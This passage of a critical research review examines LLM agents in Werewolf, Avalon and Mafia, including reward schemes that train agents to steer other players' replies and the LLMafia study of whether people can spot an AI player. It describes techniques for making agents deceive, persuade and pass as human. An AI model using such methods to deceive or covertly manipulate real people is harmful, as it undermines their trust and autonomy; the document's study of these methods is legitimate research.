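| MultiMind | 42.2% | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the number of votes that did not come from the person divided by the number of agents who could have cast them.

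MultiMind won most often and received the fewest votes from people, but the margins were small. Each kind of agent filled about 64 seats, so MultiMind led the RL-instructed agent by about one win. A person choosing among the four agents at random would give each an average of 0.25 votes per game. MultiMind received 0.19, or about 12 votes in total compared with 16 under random choice, and a shortfall of that size is quite likely to occur by chance.

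MultiMind had a larger lead in win rate and a clearer advantage in votes in the tournament without people, where it won 49.8% of its games and the next best agent won 42.3%. Zhang and colleagues think the extra training on human games made the agent better at deceiving people and slightly worse at deceiving agents, which held most of the seats in both settings.

This is plausible, but the vote counts barely support it. Averaged over both sides, MultiMind received about 0.87 votes per game in the tournament, the same as in the games with people. The gap closed because the RL-instructed agent fell from about 0.94 votes to 0.87. Each agent also had roughly 400 seats in the tournament, compared with 64 in the games with people, so the smaller lead may be noise.

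### The Stackelberg Speaker: aiming at the next reply

Some of the same researchers then built an agent that tries to influence the next person to speak. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats the current speaker as the leader and the next speaker as the follower in a Stackelberg competition, a game theory model in which the leader moves first and the follower responds. A leader who can predict the responses can choose the move that leads to the best one.

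A general-purpose language model first drafts a message and lists three desirable and three undesirable replies from the next speaker. For a werewolf, a desirable reply might agree that player 3 looks suspicious, and an undesirable one might ask about the werewolf's own vote. A smaller model, the Refiner, then rewrites the draft to make it more persuasive.

To train the Refiner, the researchers had it write eight versions of each draft. Another model, the Measurer, calculated how likely the next speaker would be to give each of the six replies after hearing each version. A version u earned the reward

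R(u) = Σ log P(wanted reply k | u) − Σ log P(unwanted reply k | u), summed over k = 1, 2, 3.

P also depends on the rules, the state of the game, the conversation so far and the next speaker's role. A version gains log 2, or about 0.69, for making one wanted reply twice as likely or one unwanted reply half as likely. The Refiner learned to favour versions that scored above the average for their group of eight.

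During training, the Measurer knew the next speaker's true role, which a real player often would not know. In an actual game, the Refiner writes only one version, which is not scored.

The reward rests on the assumption that moving the next speaker in the right direction helps to win the game, and in tests without people it did. Zhang and colleagues ran Werewolf games against the plain ReAct agent and averaged the win rates for the two sides. ReAct averaged 49%. The average rose to 64% with a Refiner that had learned only to encourage wanted replies, and to 70% with one trained on the full reward. Learning only to prevent unwanted replies made no difference. The training also made messages longer, which the researchers list as a drawback.

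### Sixteen people at tables of six agents

Sixteen volunteers each played five games of seven-player Werewolf, with two werewolves, a seer, a guardian and three villagers. Ten had played before, four knew only the rules, and two were new to the game. The other six players in each game were agents drawn at random from six kinds. These included ReCon, a prompted agent that also reasons from its opponents' point of view; LSPO, which learns to choose among groups of similar strategies; and the 2023 agent by Xu and colleagues. The Refiner edited the messages of two other agents, a copy of ReAct and a copy of LSPO.

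| Player | Win rate | All votes received per game | Reported votes from people per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.0% | 2.06 | – |
| ReAct | 20.7% | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| ReCon | 23.1% | 2.56 | 1.17 |
| Xu and colleagues' 2023 agent | 39.0% | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| LSPO | 41.3% | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| ReAct with the Refiner | 28.8% | 2.34 | 1.08 |
| LSPO with the Refiner | 44.1% | 1.58 | 0.39 |

Both agents won more often and received fewer votes with the Refiner. However, LSPO's win rate rose by only 2.8 percentage points, and the win rates combine both sides. In games without people, LSPO with the Refiner won 84% of the time as a werewolf and 29% on the village side. Each kind of agent filled about 80 seats, so four extra werewolf roles, a difference that random dealing often produces, would raise its win rate by nearly 3 points.

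The last column cannot be right as described. Zhang and colleagues define it as the average number of votes each agent received from human players per game. With six agents at the table and roughly equal numbers of each kind, the figures add up to about 5.5 votes per game from the one human player. But each player votes once a day, and a seven-player game usually has at most three rounds of voting. It could reach five only if the guardian kept blocking the werewolves' attacks. The column ranks the agents in the same order as the total votes, so it may still show whom people suspected more, but we can't subtract it from the total to find out how the other agents voted.

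### Learning from more than the final result

By October 2026, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had tested how much agents can learn from winning and losing. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), they trained one agent in games with fixed models, rewarding it with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, its average reward ended close to where it had started.

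It is hard to tell from a win or loss whether a particular message helped. A villager may correctly identify a werewolf, fail to convince the others and receive a reward of 0. The agent by Xu and colleagues had learned from wins, but it only had to choose among a few moves that a language model had already proposed. An agent that must learn what to write has far more options to consider.

In Avalon, a related hidden-role game, the assassin can still win at the end by correctly naming a particular opponent, Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues trained agents on wins alone in four separate roles, only the assassin improved clearly and steadily. The assassin's result depends heavily on that one judgement, so a win is a much better sign of good judgement than it is in the other roles.

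In further training on Werewolf and Avalon, the researchers replaced the final result with rewards for two skills. To measure social reading, the agent privately names the players it suspects, and the software checks the list against the true roles. To measure social influence, the agent states what it wants the others to do, such as vote for player 5, and the software checks whether they do it. The full reward is

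R = a × reading + b × influence + c × useful game events − penalties

where a, b and c are weights. Useful events include voting out a werewolf, and the penalties are for badly formatted answers and for revealing secret information. The researchers recorded who won but left it out of the reward.

Agents need to be good at both persuading players and finding werewolves. In a test that changed only the agents' instructions, one small model won 21% of its village-side games without special guidance, 12% when told to plan how to influence others, and 34% when also told to keep track of who might be a werewolf. An agent that is better at persuading people but not at finding werewolves may just get more villagers voted out.

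With the new reward, a team of agents on the village side of nine-player Werewolf went from winning about 10% of its games to nearly all of them. It then won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine models playing as the werewolves.

People did not play against these agents, but rated finished games played entirely by models on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters saw all the roles and the village side's private reasoning, but not whether the agents had received the training. With training, the average score for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52, and for influence and coordination from 1.54 to 2.70. The score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance.

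It is also unclear how many of the 178 ratings came from people. Zhang and colleagues attribute all of them to invited human participants, but one of their checks suggests that a language model did some of the rating. They tested whether the results changed without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, because that model overlapped with what they call the "scalable evaluator". Their "scalable" comparison had 74 pairs of games, which would account for 148 ratings and leave only 30 for people.

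Zhang and colleagues say that an agent's success against a range of models does not show that it would succeed against people, who may interpret confidence or deception differently and respond in ways that change the course of the game.

### What one person's vote can show

The training signals for all four systems came mostly from models. Votes by model players decided MaKTO's labels, and the Stackelberg Speaker learned from a model's estimate of the next reply. Only MultiMind learned much from recorded human suspicion, and GPT-4o filled gaps in that data. Games with people are therefore an important check on whether agents have learned to persuade in general or only other language models.

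MultiMind's games offer the clearest comparison between human and agent voters. The human player gave each of the five agents between 0.19 and 0.32 votes per game, and each of the other agents gave them between 0.22 and 0.29. Both voted least for MultiMind and the RL-instructed agent and most for Belief and ReAct. This is some evidence that a message that seems innocent to models also seems innocent to people. But the human figures come from 80 votes by eight people, and those votes were not independent judgements, because each person had just listened to four agents accuse and defend one another and may have agreed with a suspicion that an agent raised first.

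As in the games by He and colleagues, a single human player has little control over the result. The person casts one of five votes in MultiMind's games and at most one of seven in the Stackelberg Speaker's, so the win rates in both studies mostly reflect how the agents did against one another.

More important, there is no human group for the agent to influence. Among people, one player may notice that a message sounds odd, and others may start to look for the same thing. The agent may also win over a player everyone trusts, and the rest may follow. People can also decide together to ignore a quiet player or question a talkative one. None of this can happen when every other player is a program, and running more games with one person in each would only add more separate individuals.

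MaKTO is the exception, since at least two people sat at every table. In the published game, three people who knew one another's roles acted together and got the real seer voted out. The 30 games with random seating could have shown whether people without shared secret information also influenced one another's view of the agent. But Ye and colleagues combined those games into one win rate for each player. They did not separate the tables with two people from those with seven, or count how many people voted against MaKTO.

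## How an agent decides when to speak

MaKTO, MultiMind and the Stackelberg Speaker all spoke when the game software gave them a turn. Eckhaus and colleagues instead built an agent that decides for itself when to post in an asynchronous chat, and tested it in Mafia games with people. They released the first version of their paper in June 2025 and the final version that November.

A program cannot easily learn from examples when to post, because no dataset marks which chat messages were well timed. Eckhaus and colleagues chose Mafia as the test partly because silence and constant posting can both look suspicious in the game, and because a win is at least an indirect sign that a player communicated well.

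Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024) gave some reason to doubt that a language model could judge timing at all. In *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, they asked people and models to predict when a listener could take over in spoken dialogue, and the models did far worse. They suggest that training on written text may not prepare a model for this task, but acknowledge that better prompts might have helped. Typed chat is easier in one respect, since messages arrive whole and nobody can cut anyone off.

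Eckhaus and colleagues split the problem in two. A scheduler decides whether to post now or wait, and a generator writes the message once the scheduler has chosen to post. Both use the same backbone model, the language model that the agent calls for its decisions and messages, but with different instructions. The agent repeats the following loop for as long as the chat is open:

1. The program takes the chat as it stands and calculates what share of the messages the agent has written.
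2. Depending on that share, it picks a prompt that encourages either talking or listening.
3. The scheduler answers "send" or "wait". If the answer is "wait", the loop starts again.
4. If the answer is "send", the generator writes a message.
5. The program waits for about as long as a person would need to type the message, and then posts it.

### Asking again and again

A language model produces output only when a program calls it, so it cannot follow a chat continuously as a person does. Eckhaus and colleagues work around this by calling the scheduler at short intervals. They took the idea from *SAUCE* (Neuberger, Eckhaus and colleagues, 2024), a software platform for group discussions among language models. There, a host program repeatedly offers each participant the chance to speak, and any participant may decline. If the offers are frequent enough, the discussion resembles a conversation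 without turns. Eckhaus and colleagues compare this to a single processor switching between programs so quickly that they all seem to run at once.

In the paper's illustration, the scheduler makes one decision per second. Over nine seconds it waits four times, sends once and waits four more times. The paper does not give the interval used in the actual games, which could affect the results because how often the agent posts depends on the interval as well as on the model's judgement. Leaving out typing time, a scheduler that chooses "send" 5% of the time will post about every 20 seconds if the program prompts it once a second, and about every 100 seconds if the program prompts it every five seconds.

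### What the scheduler receives

The published prompts come from a game in which the agent was a mafia member called Jackie. They first describe the agent as a bot player with an outgoing personality who likes to take part but does not want constant attention. They then give the rules of the game, the agent's role and the time the chat opened, followed by every message so far with its timestamp, and the current time. The game's opening announcement says that the day lasts two minutes, so the model can work out how much of the day is left as well as how long the chat has been quiet.

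The prompts identify the model as a bot but include no instruction to hide this from the other players. They also do not name the agent's mafia partner, whom a human mafia player would know from the start. The printed examples are all from the first day, and the agent could presumably identify its partner from the mafia's private chat at night. Until then, nothing in the prompt would stop it from accusing its partner.

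An agent's persona and the clock probably both affect how often it posts. Neuberger and colleagues gave four model-driven characters ten minutes to agree on the trolley problem, the ethical question of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. When the prompt showed the remaining time, a shy musician and a quiet accountant stayed silent in most rounds, while an outspoken activist kept asking them for their views. This was only a small demonstration, but it suggests that the word "outgoing" in Jackie's persona may affect how often Jackie posts. Eckhaus and colleagues do not report any games with a different persona for comparison.

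The scheduler may answer only "send" or "wait". A cap of seven tokens (words or pieces of words) leaves no room for written reasoning, whereas MaKTO wrote out its reasons before acting. A repetition penalty of 0.9 slightly favours tokens that have already appeared, which may help the model reproduce one of the two permitted answers exactly.

### The 1/n rule

Before each call to the scheduler, the program compares the agent's message rate with an equal share of the conversation. If n is the number of active players, the test is

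agent's messages / all players' messages > 1/n

The agent gets the listening prompt when it has sent more than its equal share of messages, and the talkative prompt otherwise. The number of players n falls with each elimination, so the agent's target rises from one message in seven to one in five after two eliminations. Human players also post more as others are eliminated.

Eckhaus and colleagues illustrate the rule with a seven-player game in which the agent, Ronny, is a mafia member. Ronny has posted two of the nine messages so far, so his rate is about 22%. That is above an equal share of 1/7, or about 14%, so the program uses the listening prompt. The scheduler nevertheless outputs "send". Casey has just remarked that someone is protecting Ronny, and the generator writes a reply calling for players to vote for Casey.

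Ronny has now written three of ten messages. The others would have to post 11 more before his share fell back to one in seven (3/21). In general, with n players at the table, the others must post n − 1 messages for each one the agent posts before the program stops prompting it to hold back.

As the example shows, the rule influences the scheduler but does not determine its decision. Both prompts instruct the model to either send a message now or wait, and to send one only if it would be meaningful enough. The talkative prompt adds that the agent should make itself heard and be as talkative as the other players. The listening prompt tells it not to flood the discussion, and to check the names on the last few messages to see whether it has talked too much. The program has already calculated the rate but does not give it to the model, which has to estimate it from the chat.

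### Writing the message

The generator receives the same context as the scheduler, but with instructions about style instead of the question about timing. It should write one very short, casual sentence without punctuation, and match how the others write, especially in their latest messages. It should also add something new to the discussion. Several instructions forbid repetition, which suggests that repetition was a persistent problem.

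Eckhaus and colleagues also tried to teach the style by including messages from earlier games in the prompt. The model then tended to use the names of the players in those messages, who were not in the current game, so the researchers left the examples out.

The generator's settings reinforce the instructions by limiting length and repetition. A message can have at most 25 tokens, which is usually fewer than 20 words. A repetition penalty of 1.25 lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and a separate rule prevents any sequence of eight tokens from appearing twice.

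The temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from its most likely next token, is 1.3. The model divides its raw score for each token by this number before turning the scores into probabilities, so a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between the scores. If two tokens would have had chances of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1, the unlikely one now has a chance of nearly 3%. Over a whole message, this produces more unusual wording and probably more slips, such as one agent's misspelling of a player's name as "adriann". The repetition penalty may also have contributed to the misspelling if it covers the chat history, because it would make the model less likely to write any name already mentioned.

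Because the scheduler runs before the generator, it must judge whether a contribution would be meaningful enough without seeing a draft. However, deciding first uses less compute, because most decisions are to wait and require no message. The platform by Neuberger and colleagues also allows the reverse order, in which the generator writes a draft and the scheduler decides whether to post it.

### Simulated typing

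A language model can write a short message almost instantly, which would look odd in a chat with people, so the program delays each message by one second per word. Ronny's three-word message appears three seconds after the decision to send it.

Eckhaus and colleagues base this pace of one word per second on *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), which reports an average of 51.56 words a minute across about 169,000 volunteers. At 60 words a minute, the agent types somewhat faster than average. Dhakal and colleagues counted every five characters as a word, so an average typist would need about four seconds for Ronny's 17 characters.

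The volunteers memorised a sentence and then typed it as quickly and accurately as they could, so the measured speed leaves out the time a chat player spends working out what to say. The agent's pace is also the same in every game, while people's speeds vary. The slowest tenth of the volunteers typed fewer than about 26 words a minute and the fastest tenth more than 78.

Other players can keep posting while the agent "types". Eckhaus and colleagues explain that these new messages don't affect the agent's decision to post or the text of its message. They compare the agent to a person who starts a reply just as someone else adds a message. The comparison is only partly right, because a person who sees the new message can still change or delete the reply, while the agent can't. The agent may also miss more of the conversation when its message is longer.

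The prompts from Jackie's game show how an agent's reply can be out of date by the time it appears. A player called Morgan opened the chat by asking the others to "please call me stanley". One second later, the generator received a chat history containing only this message. By the time the agent's reply appeared, three other players had said hello and Morgan had completed the joke with "morgan stanley". The agent wrote that it was still thinking about Stanley being named first.

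That ten-word reply appeared eight seconds after Morgan's request, so the actual delay must have been a little shorter than the stated one second per word.

A second later the program called the scheduler again, with a history that did not yet include the agent's message. It therefore counted none of the five messages as the agent's and used the talkative prompt. With the missing message, the agent's rate would have been 1/6, which is above an equal share in a game of seven or more players, so the program should have used the listening prompt. Ten seconds later the agent posted again to say that it was still figuring out its thoughts. Morgan asked whether Jackie was still thinking, since they had only just started.

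### How much of the match is built in

Eckhaus and colleagues report that their agent's timing closely resembles that of people, and the number of messages is part of their evidence. But the 1/n rule steers the agent towards exactly this result. Suppose the agent has written k messages and the other n − 1 players have written H between them. If the agent's share is 1/n, then

k / (k + H) = 1/n, so k = H / (n − 1)

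which is the average for the other players. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would match the human average at any table, even if its model had no sense of timing.

Eckhaus and colleagues report that in the 21 games with the smaller backbone model, the agent averaged 4.28 messages per day phase and people averaged 4.54. The agent's counts also varied less than people's. The researchers suggest this may be because the human players changed from game to game, but we would also expect it from a rule that pulls the agent towards the average.

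With the larger model, the agent posted only 2.95 messages per day phase. Eckhaus and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may have chosen to be quieter. But the people in those 12 games seem to have been quieter too. Adding the games lowered the overall human average from 4.54 to 4.23, which implies that people in them posted about 3.5 messages per day phase. The agent's average fell by about 1.3 and the human average by about 1.0, so much of the change may come from a rule that ties the agent's posting rate to that of the other players. The agent still posted somewhat less than the people in its games, so the rule did not fully determine how much it posted.

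The rule also complicates the main example of strategic silence. An agent called Peyton posted twice within seven seconds, and several players then asked whether it was a bot. Peyton did not answer. After 47 seconds, when the conversation had moved on, it insulted the player who had asked first. Eckhaus and colleagues describe this as adaptive timing, in which the agent waited to attack until attention was elsewhere.

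The 1/n rule could have produced the same pattern. Eight players, including the agent, post in the published excerpt. If we count only the messages in the excerpt and assume that nobody else was left in the game, Peyton was above its equal share for the first 38 seconds of the silence. The program would then have switched to the talkative prompt, and the agent posted nine seconds later. The excerpt starts in the middle of a game, so the true rate may have been different, and the model may well have reacted to the accusations too. We cannot tell from this example whether the agent stayed silent as a strategy or because it had already posted more than its share.

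If the rule did keep Peyton quiet, this is also a weakness of the design. The calculation doesn't factor in whether someone has just accused the agent, so the program may prompt it to listen just when most people would defend themselves.

The other evidence on timing is that the gaps between messages were similar for the agent and for people, but these gaps depend partly on the message counts. A player who posts about four times in a two-minute day will average roughly half a minute between messages, whatever the reasons for posting. The gap since another player's last message depends largely on how busy the chat is, because in a busy chat almost any moment comes shortly after a post. An agent that posted at random could therefore have produced similar averages.

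Eckhaus and colleagues do not compare the scheduler with any simpler timing rule, though they propose a future comparison with an agent that speaks after every n new messages. The most informative test would keep the generator and the typing delay but let the agent post at random moments, at the same average rate. If people suspected that agent as often as the original and it won as many games, the scheduler's decisions about when to speak would have added little.

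## What happened in the 33 LLMafia games

Eckhaus and colleagues tested their agent in 33 games with people and released the records as a dataset called LLMafia. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including one agent. Games with up to ten players had two mafia members, and larger games had three. Everyone else was a bystander with no special power. In total, 93 people took part. The agent wrote 275 of the 3,593 messages in the dataset.

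In 21 games the backbone model was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. In the other 12 it was Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times as large. The researchers had limited computing resources and acknowledged that bigger models might behave differently.

Summaries of the study give different figures because it has two versions. The preprint of June 2025 covered only the 21 games with the smaller model, which involved 64 people and 2,558 messages. Eckhaus and colleagues reported there that people failed to identify the agent more than 40% of the time. The version published in November added the 12 games with the larger model. On their project page, Eckhaus and colleagues now give a failure rate of more than 85% for the larger model alone.

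The players knew that one of them was an AI but not which one. Everyone got a new character name for each game, which made it harder to recognise someone from an earlier game. Many people played more than once, and the number of seats implies an average of about 2.4 games per person. Because the 33 games shared players, one perceptive or talkative person may have affected several of them.

The researchers also seem to have run the games in two batches, one for each model, instead of randomly choosing a model for each game. The second batch had 77 human seats but added only 29 new people. Either the newcomers played repeatedly or some of the first 64 players returned, having already practiced spotting the smaller model. Any difference between the two models' results could therefore be partly due to differences between the players.

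### How much the agent wrote

The published averages for people combine all 33 games, while the preprint gives separate averages for the 21 games with the 8B model. The table below compares each agent with the people in its own games. The figures for people in the 70B games are estimates calculated from those two sets of averages.

| Average | People, all games | People, 8B games | 8B agent | People, 70B games | 70B agent |
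|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day phase | 4.23 | 4.54 | 4.28 | about 3.5 | 2.95 |
| Words per message | 3.97 | 4.19 | 10.67 | about 3.6 | 6.57 |
| Repeated messages per game | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 | about 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Different words per game | 28.70 | 31.56 | 66.67 | about 23 | 30.42 |

The 8B agent's messages were about two and a half times as long as those of the people in its games, and the 70B agent's were nearly twice as long. The instruction to write one very short sentence in the style of the other players had only a limited effect.

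Eckhaus and colleagues describe the larger model as more human-like because its messages were shorter, it never repeated itself and its vocabulary was smaller. But it posted only 64 messages in 12 games, or roughly 35 words per game, so it could hardly have used many more than 30 different words in each. The smaller model wrote roughly 107 words per game. It also had more chances to repeat itself, since it posted about ten messages per game, compared with about five for the larger model.

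To compare timing, the researchers measured the average gap between a player's message and the last one from anyone else, and the average gap between the player's own messages. Both gaps were distributed much the same way for agents as for people, with slightly less variation among agents. The researchers published these results as charts, without averages or a statistical test. As the previous section explained, posting at a similar rate would largely account for the similar gaps.

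The agent's 275 messages are only 7.7% of the total, even though it was one of about eight players and posted nearly as often as the others. The total must include more than the daytime chat. The records of the 8B games contain 122 messages per game, but people would have written only about 90 daytime messages per game even if nobody had ever left, and the agent would have added about ten. The rest probably include the mafia's private chat at night and announcements by the game software.

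### The agent as a mafia member

Jackie, a mafia member, posted early on that it was still figuring out its thoughts. Nobody had accused anyone yet, so the message only drew attention to Jackie, though looking undecided can be useful in that role.

The game that Eckhaus and colleagues use to illustrate the 1/n rule has a livelier exchange. The agent, Ronny, is in the mafia with a human player, Drew. Ronny says hello and that it is ready to play, which Casey calls suspicious. Drew accuses Casey in response. When another player points to Ronny, Ronny claims to be innocent, and Drew backs Ronny up, warning the others not to fall into Casey's trap. Ronny then calls for a vote against Casey.

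Ronny tells a direct lie here, but Drew does more to make it believable. If the group then voted Casey out, Ronny and Drew would benefit equally. The win rates have the same problem because they don't show how much each player contributed.

### Who won

The researchers report that the agent won about as often as people did, whether it played as mafia or as a bystander, and with either model. They show the win rates by role only in a chart, and don't state the percentages or the number of games in each role in the text.

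The agent could be much better or worse than people in either role without these 33 games showing it. If the software dealt roles at random, the agent would have been mafia in about nine games, five or six with the smaller model and three with the larger one. Five wins in those nine games would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 21% to 86%, and two wins in the three games with the larger model would be compatible with 9% to 99%. The agent would have been a bystander in about 24 games, and 12 wins in those would be compatible with 29% to 71%.

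The comparison for bystanders has another weakness, because the agent wins or loses with the humans on its side. About 69% of the human bystanders' results come from games in which the agent was also a bystander, so the two win rates have to be similar unless the village did very differently in the nine or so games in which the agent was mafia.

For example, suppose the village won 50% of games with the agent on its side and 30% when the agent was mafia. As a bystander, the agent would win 50% of the time, close to the 44% for people. As mafia, it would win 70% of the time, compared with 53% for people. That 17-point gap is large, but over nine games it is only about one standard error and could easily be luck.

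Eckhaus and colleagues also take the similar win rates as a sign of human-like timing, since a player who posts at odd moments might arouse suspicion and lose. This is weak evidence, because players win or lose as a team. A more direct test would compare the number of votes each agent received with the number received by people in the same role. Other researchers could run this test, since the dataset includes every vote.

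### Who the players thought was the AI

After each game, the human players named the player they thought was the AI. They were right 59.6% of the time when the AI used the smaller model and 14.86% of the time when it used the larger one. A random guess would be right 14.92% of the time at a table of average size, but closer to 15.6% in the games with the larger model, which had slightly smaller tables.

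The 14.86% figure is 11 correct answers out of 74. Random guessing would have produced between 11 and 12 on average, so the players as a group showed no ability to pick out the agent. But with 74 answers, the true identification rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%, so they may have been somewhat better than chance.

The real uncertainty is larger because players at the same table saw the same agent and could read one another's suspicions. In Peyton's game, Adrian first asked whether the agent was a bot, and four other players took up the question within 17 seconds. One player's guess, right or wrong, can spread to the whole table in this way. The 74 answers also concern only 12 performances by the agent.

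The 59.6% result is about four times the chance rate, so most players were quite good at detecting the agent, although Eckhaus and colleagues presented the result in the preprint as evidence that people struggle to do so. The published version adds the chance rate, which shows that only the larger model went unnoticed.

The gap of 45 percentage points between the models is too large to put down to luck, since it is about three standard errors even if we count each game as a single answer. But model size may not be the only reason for it. The 70B games were shorter, averaging 3.9 day and night phases instead of 4.9, and the agent posted about half as many messages per game, so players had much less to judge. Anyone who had already played with the smaller model may also have been looking for long or repetitive messages, which were much less typical of the larger one.

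Eckhaus and colleagues cite the low identification rate as further evidence that the agent's timing was human-like. But in the 8B games, most players recognised the agent even though it posted about as often as people did and with similar gaps between messages, which suggests that timing matters less than this implies. Players may have noticed its wording, especially when it repeated itself. Repeats averaged one per game with a standard deviation of 2.56, so a few games probably had many of them.

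Recognising the AI is also different from thinking it is mafia. After several players called Peyton a bot, one of them, Ari, asked, "but is Peyton mafia?" If other players also kept the two questions apart, this may help explain why the smaller model won about as often as people did even though it was so easy to recognise.

### Ratings given after the answer

Once the players knew who the agent was, they rated it from 1 to 5. The larger model had higher average ratings than the smaller one for similarity to human behaviour (4.34 versus 2.63), timing (4.34 versus 3.19) and message relevance (4.42 versus 2.99).

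These ratings are not independent of the identification result. Players who have just learned that they accused the wrong person have a good reason to call the agent human-like, while those who guessed correctly have a reason to give it a low score. About 85% of players accused the wrong person with the larger model and about 40% with the smaller one, so we would expect the ratings to differ even if players had paid no attention to how the agents wrote.

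All three scores also rose together, although they concern different things. The larger model may have been better at all of them, or players may have given one overall impression three times. Asking players to rate everyone before revealing the agent would have been more informative. Ratings of the human players would also have given a baseline, since we don't know whether an average human would have scored 4.3 or 3.5.

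### Why a classifier succeeded where people failed

A simple classifier appeared to distinguish the agent from people almost perfectly. The researchers used the program BGE-M3 to convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then used linear discriminant analysis to look for a flat boundary between the agent's embeddings and people's. The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 for the smaller model and 0.99 for the larger one, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a group's messages that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct.

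Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that the messages differ in objective ways that people often fail to notice. That is probably true, but the scores may make the differences look much clearer than they are.

BGE-M3 normally represents a text with 1,024 numbers, and the 12 games with the larger model contain only 1,035 messages. With nearly as many numbers per message as there are messages, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups in the data used to fit it, even groups assigned at random. A fair test would use messages from games left out of the fitting, but the researchers do not describe one.

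Their other results give more reason for doubt. The same method separated mafia members' messages from bystanders' messages with a score of 0.88 in the 8B games and 0.96 in the 70B games. For daytime and night-time messages, the scores were 0.91 and 0.96. A typical message was only about four words long, so it is unlikely to reveal this reliably whether its writer was mafia. All three kinds of score were also higher in the 70B games, the smaller set, as we would expect if the classifier had fitted chance patterns in the data.

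A high score may not mean much either, because the agent wrote so few of the messages. A program that labelled every message as human would find all the human ones and be right roughly nine times out of ten, which would give it an F1 score of about 0.95 for the human messages. The researchers do not specify whether their scores are for the human messages, the agent's messages or an average of the two.

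Even so, some differences were large enough to help people identify the agent. If people's average message lengths followed a bell curve, the wordiest person at a table would typically have averaged about 6.7 words per message in the 8B games and 5.2 in the 70B games. The agents averaged 10.67 and 6.57, so picking the player with the longest messages on average would probably have identified either agent in most games. The agent was also instructed not to use punctuation, while people used many question marks in the published excerpts.

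Yet people's answers in the 70B games were no better than guesses. Nobody had told them what to look for, and the average difference of about three words per message is not obvious in a busy two-minute chat. They also saw only about five messages from the agent, and they were trying to find the mafia at the same time. The classifier was trained on labelled messages from many games and only had to find the agent.

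Other research suggests that attention affects detection. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats where participants had to work out who was human. People distinguished AI participants from humans with 64% to 74% accuracy, depending on the language model. Human participants' messages averaged only 5.3 words, so detection is possible even when messages are short. These accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the identification rates in LLMafia, where players had to name one agent among several people.

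Knowing what to look for also helps. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people deciding which of two texts came from an AI averaged 65.1% correct if they were told after each answer whether they were right, and 55.4% if they weren't. LLMafia players learned the agent's identity only at the end of each game, so most of them had few chances to learn. Experience outside the games may matter too. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that these frequent users detect AI-generated text accurately, whereas earlier studies had found untrained readers unreliable.

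A result near chance is not unusual. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies of AI-generated text, voices and other content, found that 17 could not show that people did better than chance. But in one study, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot were correct about 85% of the time. LLMafia players also knew an AI was present, so a warning alone was evidently not enough to help them find the larger model.

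The classifier's task may also have been easier because some of the human players were not native English speakers. Eckhaus and colleagues note that these players' English may have differed subtly from that of a model trained mainly on English text. If so, the classifier was partly detecting this difference, and it might do less well with native speakers.

### Talkative players and the vote

The researchers also ranked each player voted out during the day by the number of messages they sent in that phase, from 0 for the quietest player to 1 for the most talkative. They found a clear peak at 1 and concluded that the most talkative players were significantly more likely to be voted out. They see this as support for an agent that avoids posting too much.

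Part of the peak could come from the scale. Every game has a quietest and a most talkative player, but the ranks in between depend on how many players remain. In a game with seven players on the first day, five on the second and three on the third, random voting would give the most talkative player a 1/7, 1/5 and 1/3 chance of elimination on those days, an average of about 23%. The same applies to the quietest player and the one exactly in the middle. The second most talkative player on the first day has a rank of 5/6, which does not occur on the later days, so fewer than 5% of eliminated players would have that rank.

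Random votes would therefore produce equally high peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. The important comparison is between the heights of the peaks at 1 and 0. The researchers single out the peak at 1, which suggests it was clearly the highest, but they do not compare it with random voting or report a significance test. The games contain only about 75 to 90 daytime votes, some involving the same people.

If the link is real, the cause may still run the other way. The researchers counted messages from the whole phase, including those a player wrote after an accusation. An accused player has to answer, and has more to answer as more people join in. In Ronny's game, for example, only one of the agent's three messages came before Casey's accusation.

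A few such replies could change the ranking. The number of messages per day phase has a standard deviation of about three among people, so at a table of seven, the most talkative player would be about two messages ahead of the next. Two extra replies could therefore move someone from second to first, and the group might have voted that person out anyway because of the original accusation.

Other explanations are possible. Talkative players may make enemies by accusing others more often, in which case the accusations would matter more than the number of messages. Mafia members may also post more than bystanders because they are trying to steer the vote. If the village identified some of them correctly, talkative players would be voted out more often even if nobody found talking suspicious.

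The timestamps in LLMafia would allow a better test of whether talking puts players at risk of elimination. Researchers could compare players in the same role, ranking them only by how many messages they sent before anyone accused or voted for them. They could also check whether players who talked a lot on one day were more likely to be eliminated on the next. If talkative players were still at greater risk, talking itself would be a more plausible cause. If the link disappeared, an agent that stayed quiet after an accusation, as Peyton did, would gain no protection from sending few messages.

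## Other ways of timing an agent's messages

The agent in the LLMafia games was not entirely free to choose when to talk, because the 1/n rule nudged it towards an equal share of the conversation. Other researchers have removed the nudge or replaced the scheduler. Almost all the evidence on these alternatives comes from games in which every player was a model.

### Leaving the choice to the model

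In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis used the same two steps as Eckhaus and colleagues, but their scheduler's prompt did not encourage the model to talk or to hold back, so that the model could choose its own strategy. They ran 35 games with GPT-4o in all ten seats and compared them with 28 human games with similar rules, mainly to see how well models and people deceive.

| Average | GPT-4o games | Human games |
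|---|---|---|
| Players | 10 | 9.5 |
| Length in days | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Messages per game | 269 | 73 |
| Words per message | 110 | 6 |
| Words per game (calculated) | about 29,500 | about 430 |

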